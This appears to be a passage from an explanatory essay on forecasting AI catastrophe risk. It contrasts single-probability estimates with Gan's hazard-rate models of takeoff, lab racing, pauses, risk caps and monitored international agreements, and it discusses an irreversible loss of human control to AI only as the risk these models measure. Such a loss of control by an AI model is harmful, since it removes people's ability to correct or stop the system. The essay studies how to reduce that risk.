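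That leaves accidents as a likelier route to a ban, but Vredenburgh argues that the accident would have to be bad enough to change policy without being bad enough to end humanity. This is close to Soares's narrow band. She also thinks it would be wrong for a regulator to allow weak safety rules in the hope of a useful accident. Cappelen and colleagues say that their advice to prepare for accidents doesn't mean causing them.

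A different critic, Leonard Dung, thinks the model makes risk look too high. Aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones, for example, and humanity may have other ways to survive that nobody has listed. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method therefore gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high because they think their four stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive. If unlisted ways saved humanity in a tenth of the cases where all four stories failed, an estimate of 60% would fall to 54%.

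## Models that replace the single number with risk over time

Most arguments about whether the single number is too high or too low concern things that change over time, such as how capable AI systems are and how much people have learned about controlling them. A model can track these quantities month by month and calculate the risk from them. Its builder has to specify how each quantity affects the others, but doesn't have to choose one probability for the whole period.

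In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models risk over time instead of as a single number. The model covers takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

In Gan's model, F is the capability of the most advanced AI, which rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods for giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, seeing inside them, and testing them. The hazard rate, λ, is for an irreversible loss of human control:

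λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here dF/dt is the speed at which capability grows. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having AI of a given capability in the world. The second term, k(F) × dF/dt, is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet.

The difference between state hazard and step hazard matters when people slow AI down. Suppose there is no safety knowledge, the state hazard is always 0.01 a month, and the rise in capability from 0 to 1 adds 0.10 of step hazard however long it takes. A 10-month takeoff has a total hazard of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and a 20-month takeoff has 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Slower progress is more dangerous here because people live with each dangerous system for longer and learn nothing in the extra time.

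Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves them, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.386 gives a probability of 75%.

That is the risk at full speed, when takeoff lasts 18 months. The hazard rate starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20. (A hazard rate can be above 1; at a constant 1.20, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70%.) Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. The chance of catastrophe before then is therefore only about 29%. If humanity reaches the last three months without a catastrophe, the chance during them is about 65%.

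If the hazard rate were constant, as in the simple race between correction and loss of control, the same 75% total would imply a 69% chance of catastrophe by that date. So two people could agree on the 75% and still disagree about whether a response in month 15 would usually be too late.

### Where the inputs come from

The main inputs are judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In the same example, the risk is about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. Gan uses this figure to set how productive safety research is in the model.

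Gan treats the government's limit as a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual rate. He chooses a productivity at which the year adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.49, which gives a 39% chance of catastrophe. The pause also adds 0.018 of state hazard, which brings the chance to 40%. Because Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's figure, the match between them is not evidence for the model.

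The concentration of danger in the last three months also results from Gan's assumptions. He assumes that three quarters of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability scale. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the strongest AI makes research ten times as fast, so takeoff reaches that upper half only after about 15 months.

Gan's model counts risk only until takeoff ends, because highly capable AI that is still under control by then might help people control its successors. If correction must keep working for decades, all of his totals are too low because they omit the later risk.

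Gan's 75% covers the whole period from the start of takeoff, so it also includes much of what Carlsmith puts in his premises on alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. It is therefore not a replacement for Carlsmith's 40%, which applies only after a trillion dollars of damage.

### What a year of delay can achieve

Under the correction premise, correction either succeeds or fails. In Gan's model, the benefit of a response depends on what people do, when they do it, and how much. Even among responses that all delay the end of takeoff by 12 months, the remaining risk varies widely. The second row of the table is from a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which uses the same model of takeoff.

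| How developers use the year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 75% |
| Slower research throughout takeoff, usual safety effort | 47% |
| One-year pause at the start, usual safety effort | 40% |
| One-year pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety | 15% |
| One-year pause with all computing power in safety, then all spare computing power in safety until takeoff ends | 2% |

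The last option would be very hard to carry out because customers would get no AI services for 30 months. The table's figures also depend on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is. If safety research achieved nothing, a year of slower research throughout takeoff would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, for the same reason as in the 20-month example.

The date of a pause matters because a month of waiting has both a benefit and a cost. If m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the system people already have, the value of a short pause is

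v = mA − w

At the start of takeoff, nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current system is fairly safe, so v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 a month. Later, less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce and waiting is more dangerous, so v becomes negative at month 15.9 with the usual safety effort. With Gan's fitted values, the same formula gives about a 90% chance of catastrophe if the one-year pause begins in month 17, compared with 40% if it begins at the start.

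But a later pause can be better, because safety research on stronger systems may be more productive and lessons from weak systems may stop applying. Gan considers a case in which the productivity of safety research triples during takeoff and half of what people learn at the start becomes useless by the end. The best time to start a pause is then month 9.2, but waiting helps only a little. The risk after the pause is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. With only one of the two changes, the best time to start is at or near the beginning.

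A pause could help even if nobody learned anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so when developers resume at full effort, they pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spend less time exposed to state hazard. In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this way, but after month 12.8, a pause without learning raises it. The benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. As Gan notes, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner warn that if step hazard rose more steeply, catching up quickly after a pause could add risk.

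A government could also cap the risk directly, and the AI Futures Project suggests a limit such as a 1% existential risk per company per month. The delay needed to stay under a cap depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays takeoff by 12 months at the productivity he fitted, 25 months at half of it, and 52 months at a quarter. A fixed pause sets the length of the delay but leaves the remaining risk uncertain. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government that promises both a strict cap and a short delay is assuming the research will be productive enough.

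### Companies that choose their own speed

These calculations don't address who would order the delay or whether companies would agree to it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that reaches the end of takeoff sooner is more likely to win it. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

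Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard falls if all three labs take one more month. Each lab's systems carry a third of the hazard, so a lab that takes the extra month alone reduces it by only V/3. That lab also loses the equivalent of 0.25% by receiving its profits a month later and 2.5% by lowering its chance of winning the prize. It therefore accepts the extra month only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least about 8.3%.

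If a common rule slows all three labs, the group gets the full benefit V. None falls behind, so the only cost is the 0.25% lost because profits arrive a month later. The delay is then worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%. So each lab may refuse a month of delay that would benefit all of them if they took it together.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
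| Three labs race | 5% | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops its capability research and the others respond | 5% | 57% |
| Three labs race | 25% | 53.6% |
| Common limit on research, with at most 12 months of delay | 5% | 47% |
| Common limit on research, with no maximum delay | 5% | 5.8% |
| Common limit on research, with no maximum delay | 25% | 4.1% |

The lowest figures require an extreme limit on capability research. With 5% of computing power devoted to safety, the common limit cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, and takeoff lasts 69 months. Anyone quoting the 4.1% as the effect of coordination should add that it assumes both this near halt to capability research and five times the usual safety share.

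Gan also finds that if each lab immediately published everything it learned about improving AI, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and publication would help foreign rivals.

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so the labs in the model race as before. Audits could still reduce the risk by leading companies to spend more on safety. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, so the risk would fall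 only to 53.6%.

This may underrate the accord, because an auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company's board to delay a new system, which would affect speed after all. Gan says the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works. The model also can't represent such a delay, because each lab chooses one research share at the start and keeps it throughout takeoff.

For the same reason, the model leaves out warning shots. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents, investigated them and changed course, but the labs in the model never do. The model's labs gain some safety knowledge without dedicated computing power, for example by studying systems already in use, but they don't gain it faster after a frightening failure. The model is therefore more useful for comparing plans made in advance than for predicting how people would react to events.

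### When a rival country can resume in secret

A common limit within one country may not be enough if another country keeps going. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that is six months behind and learns partly from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up.

If both countries agree to pause research, their computing power will still grow, so a country that secretly resumed would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. In Gan's example, after two years the rival would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader would have less time to discover the violation and respond, even though the rival's AI was no stronger than when the pause began.

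Monitoring can deter each country from cheating, but shorter warning times require more of it. Gan calculates that monitoring stops being worth its cost when the rival's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last 31.8 months. These dates depend on assumed national interests and costs, but they show how a response that is adequate at first can later fail without any new breakthrough.

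When the rival is racing, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when the rival can catch up and have very capable AI of its own. So whether a response counts as successful correction may depend on whether the forecaster is considering one country or the world.

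### Letting the danger determine the response

For pauses and caps, Gan imposes a policy and calculates its effect. Some economists instead model what policy a society would choose, so the strength of society's response is a result of the calculation. As Gan summarises this work, Charles Jones asks how much existential risk to accept in exchange for the growth AI could bring, and how much to spend on reducing it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how a society adopts a new technology while still learning about its harms. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate the risk that builds up with time from the risk that comes with progress, which is the same distinction as between state and step hazard.

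This can greatly change the effect of the other assumptions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p without precautions and p × e^(−x) if society buys x units of them. Each unit costs 5% of what a catastrophe would destroy. Society minimises its expected loss plus the cost of precautions:

p × e^(−x) + 0.05x

The total is lowest when p × e^(−x) = 0.05, so society keeps buying precautions until the remaining risk is 5%. It buys about 1.4 units if p is 20% and about 2.5 if p is 60%. In this mathematical version of sleepwalk bias, a forecaster who assumed that society would buy 1.4 units in both cases would predict a remaining risk of 15% in the second, three times the correct figure.

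The example makes society look very competent, because one decision-maker knows the danger, counts everyone's losses and acts at once. In Gan's racing model, the policy also results from choices made within the model, but competing companies make those choices. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. People can therefore take more care when the danger grows, and take more risk when safety methods improve. A forecaster who lets the response depend on the danger still has to specify who is responding.

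### Barriers without a probability

Sienicki and Sienicki study how correction would fail, but they do not calculate a risk. For each possible route to catastrophe, they ask what would make barriers such as testing, containment, government action, intervention and recovery fail.

These models compare the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of people's ability to control them, but a widening gap doesn't always mean disaster. Existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and a gap that never widens may already be too large. If new capabilities arrive faster than people can assess them, developers can sometimes delay a release until the assessment is done. Sienicki and Sienicki don't put a number on the gap because capabilities and control have no agreed common unit. Gan avoids this problem by measuring safety knowledge in terms of how much it reduces the hazard, but acknowledges that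 nobody has measured real safety research this way.

They also object to formulas that calculate risk by multiplying capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and other factors. Such a formula gives zero risk if any factor is zero, but people could still misuse an AI with no autonomy. Catastrophe also doesn't have to begin with an accident. People might gradually hand over important decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. A model of takeoff or a premise that begins with a trillion dollars of damage could leave out this route entirely.

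A barrier analysis helps us decide what to repair. For example, we can see that OpenAI's decision to let its test continue before the Hugging Face attack needs attention, even without knowing how often similar decisions would go wrong. Choosing between improving such decisions and improving containment is harder, because with a limited budget we need at least a rough idea of how much each would reduce the risk.

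### What the extra detail costs

Gan has to set 16 targets and assumptions before he can fit the remaining values in his racing model. Many of them are as uncertain as the 40% they might help someone estimate. The risk from racing would rise from 75% to 89% if safety research were a quarter less productive than he assumes, and fall to 44% if it were twice as productive. Reporting one result as 53.6% therefore suggests much more precision than the inputs allow.

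The model also cannot be fitted to some plausible takeoffs. If takeoff at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would make the labs settle on the 50% research share that Gan assumes. He reports that median forecasts for this part of takeoff from the AI Futures Project, his main source, range from 9 to 18 months. If he instead keeps the strength of competition fixed, labs in the shorter takeoffs put as much as possible into research, and the risk is 77% to 79%.

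Other conclusions depend less on the assumed numbers. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts it sharply, to 3.8%. The reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The results depend on the choice of equations as well as the numbers in them. Gan tests several policies under ten versions of how safety research works. Setting minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers reduces the risk in all ten, by between 15 and 71 points. A monthly cap on risk could reduce it by 74 points or raise it by 24, depending on the version. Knowing that the minimum shares help in every version is more useful to a regulator than knowing the exact risk in any one of them.

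*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), a paper from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, makes a good case for using numbers despite such problems. The method divides a risk into steps, and experts give a most likely value and a range for each. A simulation then combines the ranges into a spread of possible results. This can show where experts disagree and which uncertainty matters most. It also makes predictions easier to check. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from AI-assisted hacking and no increase appears, something in the model is wrong.

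Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are scarce, which makes their models hard to validate. They have tested the method most on cyberattacks, which happen often enough for people to learn from mistaken forecasts, but takeoff may happen only once. A forecaster can ask experts for ranges on all 16 of Gan's inputs, but the spread of results would mostly reflect those experts' beliefs, as in the *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* simulation.

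### Splitting the correction premise by speed and date

A forecaster who doesn't trust 16 inputs can still use more than one. The speed of takeoff affects how much time people have to respond, and its date affects how much they can prepare, so the forecaster can split the correction premise by speed and date. The table shows this split with invented numbers. As before, the weights must be conditional on the first four premises.

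| When takeoff begins | How long it lasts | Weight | Chance that correction fails | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | Less than a year | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
| Before 2035 | A year or more | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| 2035 or later | Less than a year | 10% | 60% | 6 points |
| 2035 or later | A year or more | 40% | 15% | 6 points |
| All cases | | 100% | | 40% |

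This gives the same 40% as Carlsmith, but it also lets us update the estimate with new information. If we learned that takeoff would last less than a year, the probability of failed correction would rise to 22/30, or 73%. If we learned that takeoff wouldn't begin before 2035, the probability would fall to 12/50, or 24%.

Learning that takeoff will begin after 2035 makes a slow takeoff more likely, because late takeoffs in the table are more often slow, but delaying takeoff until then need not make it slower. A policy that moved all early takeoffs past 2035 without changing their length would leave 30% of them shorter than a year, so the probability of failure would be 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 15%, or 28.5%. Even this assumes that people would use the extra years to prepare as well as they would have if takeoff had always been going to be late.

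The split also helps in choosing between policies. Halving the failure rate in takeoffs of a year or more would lower the total from 40% to 31%. Halving it in shorter takeoffs would lower the total to 29%, even though they have less than a third of the probability.

The table needs only seven estimates: four failure rates and three weights, since the fourth weight is whatever remains. It leaves out much of what Gan models, such as what developers do during a pause. To choose between two kinds of pause, it is worth building the larger model and checking whether the better option stays better when the assumptions change. Each row should also include a sentence describing the response the forecaster expects, so that nobody later counts the same laws or pauses twice.

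One number is enough when someone only needs the total risk over a fixed period and the 40% already averages over the right paths. It is also enough to find out whether two people disagree about correction or about another premise, or to make a decision that depends only on whether the risk is above some level. With Carlsmith's other five probabilities, for example, the total risk is above 1% as long as correction has at least an 8% chance of failing. Someone who would act on any risk above 1%, and is confident that the chance of failure is more than 8%, doesn't need to know how that chance varies from month to month.
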